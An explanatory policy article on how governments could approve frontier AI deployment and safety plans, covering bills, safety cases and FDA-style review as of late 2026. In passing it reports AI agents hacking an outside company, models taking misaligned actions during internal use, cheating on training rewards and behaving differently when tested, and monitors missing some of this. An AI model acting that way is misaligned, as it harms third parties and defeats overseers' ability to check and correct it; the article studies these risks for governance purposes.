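# Regulatory approval of AI deployment and safety plans: who reviews them, how closely, and what an approval means

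## Basic terms, and which AI approvals exist today

Regulatory approval of artificial intelligence means that a developer needs another party's permission before it may lawfully deploy an AI system or rely on its safety plan. Deploying a system means making it available to others; running a model only for a company's own staff is internal use. A safety plan, which several laws call a framework, is the developer's written account of the risks it will test for, the limits it sets and what it will do when a system reaches them. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell call this arrangement approval regulation. Drug makers and nuclear operators have worked under it for decades, but most AI developers never have.

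In 2023 it looked as if developers of the most powerful AI models might soon need licences. OpenAI was openly advocating them at the time, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The paper compares nine frameworks for governing such models, six of them US state bills. It finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, and that those that became law stayed close to what the companies were already doing. Government review usually doesn't involve a permit, and the quickest way to see what it does involve is to follow one release through the different forms of control.

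### One release under six forms of control

Tern, an invented company, has trained a general-purpose model and wants to sell access to it from 1 March. It is a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day. Laws often define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations in training, including later substantial modifications. Tern's tests show that the model is good at finding security holes in software, but its staff disagree about whether it could use them to do serious damage outside a laboratory.

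The lightest duty is to publish a plan. Tern posts its safety plan on its website, with the sensitive parts redacted, and releases the model on 1 March. No official has to read the plan first. If Tern later skips a test it promised, a state attorney general may be able to sue, but no one had to agree that the promised tests were adequate. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly impose this kind of duty, and they also require companies to report serious incidents.

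Under a notice duty, Tern must tell a named office that it has trained a model above a certain size, or that it is about to release one. The office keeps the letter on file and knows whom to question, but Tern does not have to wait for a reply. In the European Union, for example, the maker of a general-purpose model that crosses a computing threshold must notify the European Commission. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services also require a filing, but it works much more like an approval, because regulators examine the file and companies in practice wait for the result before they open a service to the public. The difference is whether Tern would get into trouble for launching without an answer.

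Under voluntary government testing, Tern gives official testers access to its model for some weeks before March. The testers tell Tern what they found, and Tern may release the model on 1 March whether or not it fixes the problems. In the United States, the testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department whose methods are covered later, under review by agencies. By June 2026, CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary 30-day window for early access by national security agencies. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

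An outside audit requires Tern to hire a firm to check whether it did what its plan promised, and perhaps whether the plan was adequate. Whether the audit amounts to an approval depends mostly on timing. A yearly audit does not affect what Tern can do on 1 March. An audit that Tern must pass before release is an approval by a private reviewer, whatever the statute calls it. Senator Maria Cantwell's outline of October 2026 comes close to that. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, independent audits would verify that developers meet federal safeguards before they release covered models. Illinois requires outside evaluation under SB 315, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used it, as CSIS notes.

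Six companies have also promised audits through an accord rather than a statute. Their chiefs signed it with Trump in September, and *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (WPXI) describes it as voluntary. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports the White House's dates: an external auditor for each company by 31 December 2026, and a board committee that "will aim" to review compliance by 31 January 2027.

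A power to suspend is different in kind because it lets the government stop Tern, whether or not it approved anything beforehand. Tern can launch on 1 March without asking, and an official may order it to halt afterwards, or on 28 February if the power extends to blocking releases. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", a phrase WLRN quotes in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Some older powers can already be used this way. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the federal government used an export control directive, a tool not designed for reviewing AI, to cut off non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

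Only a requirement for approval before release stops Tern from deciding for itself whether to launch on 1 March. Tern must apply and wait, and if it launches before it gets an answer, it breaks the law even if the model never harms anybody. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up such a scheme for advanced models in the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it a full licensing regime.

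Hashim and colleagues add, in passing, that MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That is hard to square with the law, because the June order left the decision to launch with the companies. It may be a fair description of the pressure on developers, since one that has watched the government use export controls on a competitor might well treat a request as an instruction. But the paper offers no evidence for this, and a company that gives way to pressure has not received an approval.

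The six forms are ordered from weakest to strongest by what the law allows the government to do. Their practical effects on developers don't always follow that order. A compulsory audit backed by fines could change more at Tern than a shutdown power that no secretary is willing to use.

### Four choices in every regime

An approval law has to specify what the reviewer judges. The reviewer could judge Tern's safety plan, so that one decision in January covers every model Tern then builds according to the plan. If the reviewer judges a particular model instead, Tern might file a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a particular use. The reviewer could also judge whether Tern itself is competent to do this work. The choice matters because a good plan can still produce a bad model, and a reviewer who looks only at plans would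 not examine that model.

An agency, a court or a private verifier can do the judging. MONITOR and FRONTIER both rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to assess developers. Under the SAFE AI Act, a third proposal in Congress, the government's own evaluators would instead test from inside the companies, as Hashim and colleagues explain. The work can also be divided, with a private firm testing, an agency deciding and a court hearing the appeal.

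What happens if the reviewer stays silent is less obvious, and probably more important in practice. Suppose Tern applies on 1 February and has heard nothing by 1 March. Tern can go ahead if the reviewer only has the power to block, but must wait if the rule requires approval. Under an approval rule, an agency with too few staff can therefore hold up a harmless model for a year without ever refusing it. Legislators can soften this by treating an application as granted after, say, 60 days, but then the same agency approves models simply by failing to respond in time.

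The last choice is who bears the burden of proof. Tern's evidence is inconclusive, because the model finds holes in software but nobody knows how much harm would follow. If Tern must show that the model is acceptably safe, it cannot release the model. If the government must show that the model is dangerous, the same evidence lets Tern release it. Under Anthropic's own draft bill, an extreme version of the second rule, Commerce could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026). Because the risks of AI are poorly understood, inconclusive evidence will be common, and the burden of proof may then decide more cases than the safety standard does.

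### Contested applications, and what a yes means

An application is contested when another party appears before the reviewer to oppose it with its own evidence and arguments. Otherwise it is uncontested, and the reviewer hears only from the applicant. A sceptical official does not make an application contested. She can ask Tern hard questions, but the answers will come from Tern unless she has the staff and computing power to find them herself.

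Most applications to deploy AI would probably be uncontested unless the law appointed somebody to argue against them. A rival could oppose Tern's application, but it will be filing its own next year and may not want to raise the standard. Advocacy groups would surely want to oppose it, if the law let them take part and read a file full of security details and trade secrets. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of a Senate draft that would let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. A refusal may therefore get a second, adversarial review that an approval never gets, because a developer has reason to challenge only a refusal.

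Once the reviewer has said yes, Tern's sales staff will want to print "approved by the US government" on the website. That phrase could mean a finding that Tern met the stated requirements, or an endorsement, in which the reviewer itself vouches for the product. A finding can't be worth more than the requirements behind it. If the rule requires a plan that covers five headings, a plan with five feeble paragraphs passes, and the finding is accurate. Similarly, a driving examiner certifies that a driver met the standard of the test, not that she will never crash. Buyers, journalists and juries may well mistake a finding for an endorsement. A reviewer can also approve without any check that could have led to refusal or change, which is called rubber-stamping, and the certificate would look the same from outside.

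### The position in December 2026

The table gives each instrument's status in early December 2026. "Plan" in the middle column means a duty to write a safety plan and, in the American instruments, to publish at least part of it.

| Instrument | Form of control | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements and the June 2026 executive order (US) | Government testing before release | Voluntary |
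| White House accord, September 2026 (US) | Internal controls, outside audit | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Plan and notice for the most capable models; Commission may restrict or withdraw a model | Law, in force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Assessment before sale, mostly by the maker itself | Law; main duties start December 2027 and August 2028 |
| China, generative AI services | Filing that works much like approval | Binding rules since August 2023 |
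| California SB 53 | Plan, incident reports | Law, in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Plan, incident reports | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Plan, compulsory outside audit | Law |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | US Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing and standards; power to block | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Plan, outside audit, power to suspend | US House bill, in committee; rewrite under way |
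| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Power to suspend | US House bill, in committee |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Power to block releases | Senate negotiation; no public text as of mid-September |
| Cantwell framework | Outside audit before release | Policy outline |
| Sanders–Casar superintelligence bill | Ban, plus a halt to advanced development until rules exist | Proposal; Sanders plans to revive it in January |
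| Anthropic draft bill | Plan, outside audit, halt by court order | Private draft |

None of the American laws in the table makes a frontier developer wait for a yes. Anyone in the United States who speaks of AI approval in late 2026 is talking about a bill, or about something voluntary. (California's laws on private verifiers belong with the section on those verifiers.)

Europe comes closer to requiring approval for high-risk systems, a legal category that covers uses such as hiring and some medical devices. Makers of these systems must complete an assessment before selling them, and for certain products an outside body must certify the result. But legislators have postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). There is no approval process for general-purpose models.

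*New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026) reports that New York's law will take effect soon. In June, CSIS described Illinois's SB 315 as recently approved, and by September Trahan's office was counting Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills pending. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's earlier and much tougher SB 1047 in September 2024.

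The federal proposals are at very different stages, which press coverage often obscures. The SAFE AI Act was still an outline on 19 November, when the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) called it forthcoming in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. By 4 December it was a discussion draft. The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is even less settled. In September, WLRN listed it among bills that their sponsors had announced but not introduced, and TechRadar reports in *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* that Sanders plans to bring it back when the new Congress meets.

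The FRONTIER Act is the hardest to describe because two versions are in circulation. Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first in July. It would have stopped states from adding "new substantive obligations" in the fields it covers. Trahan then began to rewrite it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would displace only weaker state laws, widen incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build their successors with little human involvement). Trahan published a summary on 19 November, but the text was still unavailable a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). By 4 December, Hashim and colleagues were treating the revision as one of three serious bills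 under consideration, and Obernolte had not formally joined it.

### Prospects after the November elections

Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Saxena reports that Obernolte hoped in September for a floor vote in December, and Representative Ted Lieu wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed before the deadline. Both bills are still in committee, so neither outcome looks likely. The new Congress will be friendlier to such bills. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats won by Democrats, and Cantwell may return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Blocking stronger state laws has also become less popular, since none of the three leading bills would do it. Some of the industry is now asking for a law. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that includes government authority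 to block unsafe models, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

Under the Senate's usual 60-vote rule, 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to pass a bill. If Trump, who prefers what he calls self-policing, vetoed it, an override would need two thirds of each chamber, including roughly 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. So far the three bills have only one Republican sponsor between them, on the SAFE AI Act. That act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other provisions would begin only after 18 months. Even if it were enacted in January 2027, most of its requirements would not apply until the middle of 2028. States may well act first, since Lau and colleagues count six more governorships for the Democrats and full control of six more state governments.

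## What the developer files, and the standard it must meet

A developer must state in its application whether the reviewer is to judge the company, its safety plan, a model or a single use of that model. To get a licence as a company, Tern would file its staff list, security arrangements and record of past incidents, and the licence would cover everything it went on to build. To get approval for one use, such as hospital security teams scanning their own networks, Tern might file evidence about that use, and the approval would not extend to anything else it sells.

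When an approval covers something narrow, the reviewer knows more about what it is approving, but the developer has to seek approval more often. Approving each use works for a medical device that does one job, but it works badly for a general-purpose model because customers invent most of the uses after release. The practical options for frontier AI are therefore to approve the plan or the model, and the American bills mostly start with the plan.

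### Approving a plan and approving a system

A plan sets out what the developer promises to do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes how the company assesses and reduces the most severe risks, and is meant to satisfy both California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. It covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal use, where a model might get around the company's oversight.

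Suppose Tern's plan rules out release if the model can break into a defended network without human help, unless outside testers have failed to get past the safeguards. The promise is sound, and the reviewer is right to approve it in January. In February the model breaks into 3 of 40 test networks. A competitor launches the same week, and Tern's managers dismiss the three successes as noise and launch too, so the approval protects nobody.

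A company can also follow a weak plan exactly. In 1937 S.E. Massengill, an American drug maker, tested a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance. It passed, and the company shipped 633 crates. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. An auditor who had checked only whether Massengill ran its usual tests would have found nothing wrong. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for AI approval, uses this case to explain why Congress made drug makers submit evidence of safety before sale.

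The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with these two failures separately. Every large developer would have to hire an auditor once a year to report whether it had "substantially complied" with its own plan. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether the plan and the safeguards were adequate. A developer counts as very large if, over three years, it took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. If Tern took in $2 billion and spent $4 billion, it would face only the compliance audit. Its plan would have to meet minimum requirements from the Commerce Department and explain how Tern uses outsiders to test its safeguards, but no verifier would have to find the plan adequate.

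### When the developer has to file

The developer can file the most evidence just before release, because the model is finished and staff have been using it for weeks. By then, though, the model has already posed some of its risks without review. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents (models that act through software tools) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule that applied only to release would not have covered the work that led to this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the incident that developers should not rely on sandboxes (isolated test environments) alone to contain highly capable models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

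Requiring approval before internal use, rather than before release, would bring the review earlier but leave the developer with less evidence to file. Some faults appear only when employees give a model real work. OpenAI has described sessions of internal use in which a model took misaligned actions, meaning actions its developers did not intend. The company later replayed a small set of these sessions to test a new monitoring system, which caught considerably more of the actions than had been caught before. OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. A developer could include such an experiment in an application to release a model, but not in an application to begin using it internally.

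Before training, there is no model to test. Tern could file forecasts of what the model will be able to do, a description of how the company secures its computers, and promises about monitoring. This is weak evidence, but only requiring approval at this point can prevent a dangerous model from being created, and so from being stolen. Regulators can also review evidence during training, because training has stages. In reinforcement learning (RL), an existing model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The developer can stop between runs, test the latest saved version and file the results before continuing.

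Some developers already require safeguards earlier for more dangerous models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability needs safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. This seems a sensible rule for a statute to copy, if someone measures the capability in time. By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model moved from research into internal use, and another before release. OpenAI conducts both reviews itself, so neither is a regulatory approval.

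The FRONTIER Act requires its main filing at release, with no waiting period. A developer must publish a report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so Tern could publish the report and launch the model at the same time. For internal use, a large developer would send the Commerce Department a summary of catastrophic risks, normally every three months. The bill also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but that statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contact details.

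### The safety case

The release report in the FRONTIER Act would include the model's languages, its intended use, and the results of the developer's risk assessments. It would not have to explain why those results mean that the model is safe, as a safety case does. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries were using safety cases before AI developers became interested in them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, which leaves someone else to decide how much risk is acceptable.

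A safety case has three parts, and Tern's might look like this:

- **Claim.** Selling access to the model through Tern's own servers for one year does not create an unacceptable risk of a serious cyberattack.
- **Evidence.** With its filters off, the model broke into 3 of 40 test networks. With the filters on, it broke into none. Outside testers spent 200 hours trying to get round the filters and succeeded twice, and Tern closed both gaps.
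- **Argument.** The model is dangerous only without its filters, the filters hold against skilled people, and Tern can cut off any account that gets through within an hour.

A reviewer could accept every figure here and still reject the case. Tern assumes that 200 hours of testing can represent what thousands of attackers will try over a year, and that its test networks resemble real ones. It filed no evidence that an hour is fast enough. The claim also depends on how Tern supplies the model. If Tern published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone could remove the filters, and the argument would fail even though the model was the same.

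*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses four categories of argument. The simplest is that the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe, and another is that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one. Tern can't make the first argument because its model has already broken into three networks, so its whole case rests on controls. As models improve, more developers will be in that position, and reviewers will have to judge filters, monitoring and company discipline as well as the model.

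There is now a real set of claims to compare with Tern's. In November OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, a group that studies AI misalignment, put a team inside the company for four months. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, which here means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions:

- training did not encourage subversion;
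- strong tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Much of the safety case depends on the last claim, because a record with no attempts is reassuring only if someone would have noticed an attempt. A good safety case would show this dependence, which a list of four separate passes would hide.

Models may behave differently when they detect a test, so good test results in a developer's application may not show how a model will behave in use. Writing a safety case also doesn't guarantee careful thought, as the one for Britain's Nimrod aircraft showed.

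### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed moving this kind of document much earlier, so that developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

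Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had put its largest planned RL run on hold while staff did smaller runs and gathered "more evidence of alignment". The September guidelines set out what such evidence should consist of.

They cover three kinds of safeguard. Alignment training aims to avoid teaching bad habits. Staff and AI agents would check the training tasks for flaws that let a model earn rewards by cheating. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set thresholds that would block progress. Containment means hardening the sandboxes, attacking them repeatedly to find gaps, and storing tamper-proof records of what agents did. Under monitoring, the run would pause automatically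 if no one acknowledged a priority alert in time.

The rules on who decides are more interesting for anyone designing an approval law. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes them. After the training team writes its safety case, someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. If anyone finds a new problem that could undermine it, such as a security hole, the company starts its plan for pausing every affected run.

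That is a better procedure than most of the bills contain, because it assigns someone to argue against the application. But everyone with a veto works for the applicant, and the guidelines cover only RL training, not internal use or release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks that completing the full list would put developers far ahead of current practice, but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also extend the veto to the board and to technical staff.

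A dissent report also depends on how safe its author feels. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety-case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they worried the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that it had dismissed the researchers for breaking rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns, according to *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* in the Financial Express. Outsiders can't settle that dispute. Either way, an employee who writes a dissent report is criticising people with power over her career, a problem an outside reviewer would not have.

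By 18 November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. At the end of that month its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed something similar for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to cross a set capability threshold. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their scores, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published. The proposal doesn't say who would receive companies' applications and enforce the thresholds, or what part governments would play.

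### Three standards for the same application

Once the file is complete, the reviewer needs a rule for approving or rejecting it. The easiest rule to apply is that the developer must have done what its own plan promised, because an auditor can check this from records without estimating any risk. But this rule rewards developers for promising little. If Tern promises ten tests and runs nine, it fails, while a rival that promises five and runs all five passes.

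A fixed risk limit removes that incentive by setting the same maximum for everyone, for example a 0.01% chance of catastrophe a year. But it is hard to agree on the number and then to measure whether a developer stays below it. METR (2025), a research group that tests frontier models, noted that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. Companies have mostly avoided numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires that risks be "sufficiently minimized", which a reviewer could interpret strictly or generously.

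The FRONTIER Act takes another route and weighs risk against benefit. "Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" means enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. The incident must also involve one of these:

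- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- a cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Because the harm must come from a "single incident", ten thousand unconnected frauds of $1 million each would not count, even though they would cost $10 billion in total. The definition also excludes falls in share prices and harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. This is the July test, and the rewrite may change it.

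Here is how the test would work with invented numbers. Tern's model is likely to bring benefits worth $20 billion, and the worst outcome is a $10 trillion loss. If the probability of that loss is 0.1%, the expected loss is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion. The benefits are larger, so the model passes. If the probability is 0.3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails. The break-even point is 0.2%. (The bill doesn't tell the reviewer to multiply probability by size, but that is the natural way to consider them together.)

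The table applies all three standards to Tern's model, assuming that Tern has kept every promise in its plan.

| Standard | What the reviewer must know | Result if the risk is 0.1% | Result if the risk is 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own plan | What Tern promised and did | Pass | Pass |
| Fixed limit of 0.01% | Probability of catastrophe | Fail | Fail |
| Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Probability, size of the loss, value of the benefits | Pass | Fail |

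Counting benefits is reasonable, because a fixed limit would block a model that was about to save a million lives as readily as one that wrote advertisements, and delay also harms people. But the benefit test sets no maximum risk. If Tern claimed benefits of $2 trillion, the test would permit a risk of almost 20%. It also adds together gains and losses that fall on different people, since Tern and its customers collect most of the $20 billion and everyone shares the $10 trillion loss. And it can let a developer skip a cheap precaution. A $100 million safeguard that halved the risk from 0.1% to 0.05% would reduce expected losses by $5 billion, yet Tern has already passed the test without it.

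This matters only if a reviewer can tell a 0.1% risk of catastrophe from a 0.3% risk, and no present method seems able to do that. Direct testing would take far too many trials. If people use the model a billion times in a year, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe is about one catastrophe per trillion uses, and 0.3% is about three. Tern could run a million tests and expect to see no catastrophes in either case. Learning from experience would also take too long, because a regulator would need to observe about 1,500 comparable releases without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the risk was below the break-even point.

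The alternative is to build the number from parts: the chance that a capable group tries, the chance that the filters fail, and the chance that defenders respond too late. Experts can estimate each part, which may well show where the danger lies. But an error of a factor of three in any one estimate would reverse the verdict. The estimate of the benefits is no more reliable, because it is a forecast, and the developer has both the best data and the strongest motive to be optimistic. If Tern raised its estimate of the benefits from $20 billion to $40 billion, the model would pass at 0.3%.

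The test could still decide extreme cases. A model with a 10% chance of causing that loss fails on any plausible estimate of its benefits to customers, and a small model with no dangerous capabilities passes. For models between these extremes, the reviewer would be choosing a number by judgment. The law would be better if it acknowledged this and specified whether to favor approval or rejection when the evidence is inconclusive.

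### Medicines, aircraft and AI

Medicines are the usual model for approval before sale, and the usual objection is that AI is too different from medicines. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell 2024) makes the most careful version of this objection. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a government licence depends, at least partly, on experiments that meet a minimum standard. It identifies four places where this model fits frontier AI weakly, at least if regulators apply it in a simple way.

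One difficulty is defining the product. Patients take the same molecule that the drug company tested, but an AI model changes with its instructions, its tools and any further training, so the version sold may differ from the version tested. It also isn't obvious who should apply for approval when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third builds it into a service.

Carpenter and Ezell also point to Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can put reliable odds on the outcomes. A drug trial works because results from 3,000 patients help predict how the drug will affect the next three million. There is no comparable sample of AI catastrophes, which also makes the FRONTIER Act's arithmetic so hard to use. Finally, the risks may extend beyond a model's users. A drug's side effects mostly harm the people who take it, whereas an attack by one user of a model can harm millions who never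 used it. Weighing benefits against harms for the typical user, as drug regulators do, would miss most of that harm.

*Certified Safe* also appeared in 2024 and reaches a more hopeful conclusion, partly because it takes aircraft as its main model. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies each type of aircraft before airlines can use it. The paper cites only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, a record that ended when an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025. It argues that frontier AI suits approval because high training costs keep the number of models to review small, developers build them in much the same order of steps, and a regulator with access could learn what only the companies now know.

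Its scheme would start with any model that a developer plans to train above a large computing threshold, and would have several gates:

1. Before training, the developer needs a *training authorisation*. It files details of the model, a timetable and estimates of how capabilities will grow, and the regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides write a *certification basis*. The regulator lists the requirements for that model, and the developer plans experiments to show that it meets each one.
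3. After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a *deployment card*, which states the conditions of lawful deployment and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

This answers part of the objection. The product becomes one model under stated conditions, and the requirements can differ between models. Because the process begins before training, the regulator can require protection against theft before the model exists. A deployment card could also require the developer to limit what later companies do with the model, although those limits would be hard to enforce.

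*Certified Safe* doesn't resolve the uncertainty about how to define and test readiness for deployment. Two of the five major challenges it names are writing a complete list of requirements that would guarantee readiness and devising reliable experiments to test each one. The others are developers who evade the process (for instance, by using models internally without permission), a computing threshold that may catch safe models, and the burden on American innovation. Its urgent recommendations include better evaluation techniques and early work on defining readiness. Carpenter and Ezell likewise expect better testing and lessons from other AI rules to overcome some of the difficulties they raise. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a regulator can usefully do in the meantime.

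Regulators need more knowledge to set and check some gates than others. A regulator with good engineers could already check a developer's security before training, because people know how to test whether a data centre can be broken into. It could also confirm that monitoring works and that someone has the authority to stop a run. Writing the certification basis is much harder, because it requires a list of tests that a dangerous model would fail, and nobody yet has a list that reviewers could trust.

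## Review by a specialised agency

A reviewer can learn a lot about a model without a settled list of tests, as long as it can look beyond the developer's application. Tern reported that its model broke into 3 of 40 test networks. An official who reads only the application can ask whether 3 in 40 is too many, but an agency with investigative powers can demand the logs of all 40 attempts. It might discover that Tern's software had cut the model off after two hours in nine of the failures.

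The agency could then rerun those nine attempts with a longer limit. If the model succeeded in six of them, its success rate would rise from 3 in 40 to 9 in 40. Inspectors could ask the engineer who ran the tests why she had chosen two hours. Perhaps she was saving money on computing, or a longer run had gone badly and her manager had told her to leave it out. The agency's staff might also remember from other applications that two developers had let their models run for a whole day. Hardly anyone else could make that comparison, because developers tend to keep such details to themselves. The next time a company applied, the staff would ask about time limits first.

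The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works in this way on new medicines, and it can refuse them.

### How the FDA reviews a new drug

The FDA gets involved years before a company applies to sell anything. A company that wants to try a new drug on people must send the agency its trial plan, and can begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Once the trials are over, the company files a new drug application, and the review goes roughly like this:

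1. FDA staff take up to 60 days to check that the application is complete enough to review. If it isn't, they can refuse to file it.
2. Doctors and statisticians work through the raw data. The company submits results for each patient, so the agency can repeat the company's analysis and then try others. If a drug looks effective only when the analysis leaves out patients who quit the trial, the statisticians can put them back and see whether the effect survives.
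3. Inspectors visit some of the clinics that ran the trials and compare the submitted data with patients' records. They may inspect the factory too.
4. In difficult cases the agency may call an advisory committee of outside experts, who question the company and the FDA's own reviewers, usually in public, and often vote. The agency doesn't have to follow the vote.
5. The FDA sends a decision letter. An approval letter lets the company sell the drug for stated uses. A complete response letter lists the deficiencies that prevent approval, and the company can fix them and resubmit.

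Inspections can catch problems that a review of documents would miss. In 2002 FDA inspectors visited the doctor who had enrolled the most patients, more than 400, in a large safety study of the antibiotic Ketek. They found signs that she had fabricated data, and she later went to prison. But FDA managers still presented the study to an advisory committee in January 2003 without mentioning the problem. In any large organisation that separates investigating from deciding, there is a risk that evidence won't reach the people who need it.

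The FDA aims to decide on standard applications within ten months and priority applications within six. For entirely new drugs, that period starts only after the 60-day check, so companies wait about twelve months for a standard review and eight for a priority one. If the agency misses its target, the drug stays off the market.

The FDA often refuses applications for new drugs in the first round. Its researchers looked back at 302 applications submitted between 2000 and 2012 and found that the agency had approved half in the first round and almost three quarters in the end. Of the 50 novel drugs that the FDA's drug centre approved in 2024, about three quarters got through in the first round, but that share isn't a pass rate because it leaves out every drug the agency has never approved.

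Review by a specialised agency takes a lot of people. The FDA had roughly 20,000 employees before the US health department announced in March 2025 that it would cut 3,500 jobs there. The department promised to spare drug reviewers and inspectors, but these staff depend on colleagues who maintain databases, arrange travel and organise committee meetings.

An AI agency would have one advantage over the FDA. Drug reviewers can recalculate the results of a trial with 3,000 patients, but they can't run the trial again. If the agency's testers had the model and enough computing power, they could repeat a developer's experiments in days and add their own, although the model may notice that it is being tested.

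### Government testers in the United States and Britain

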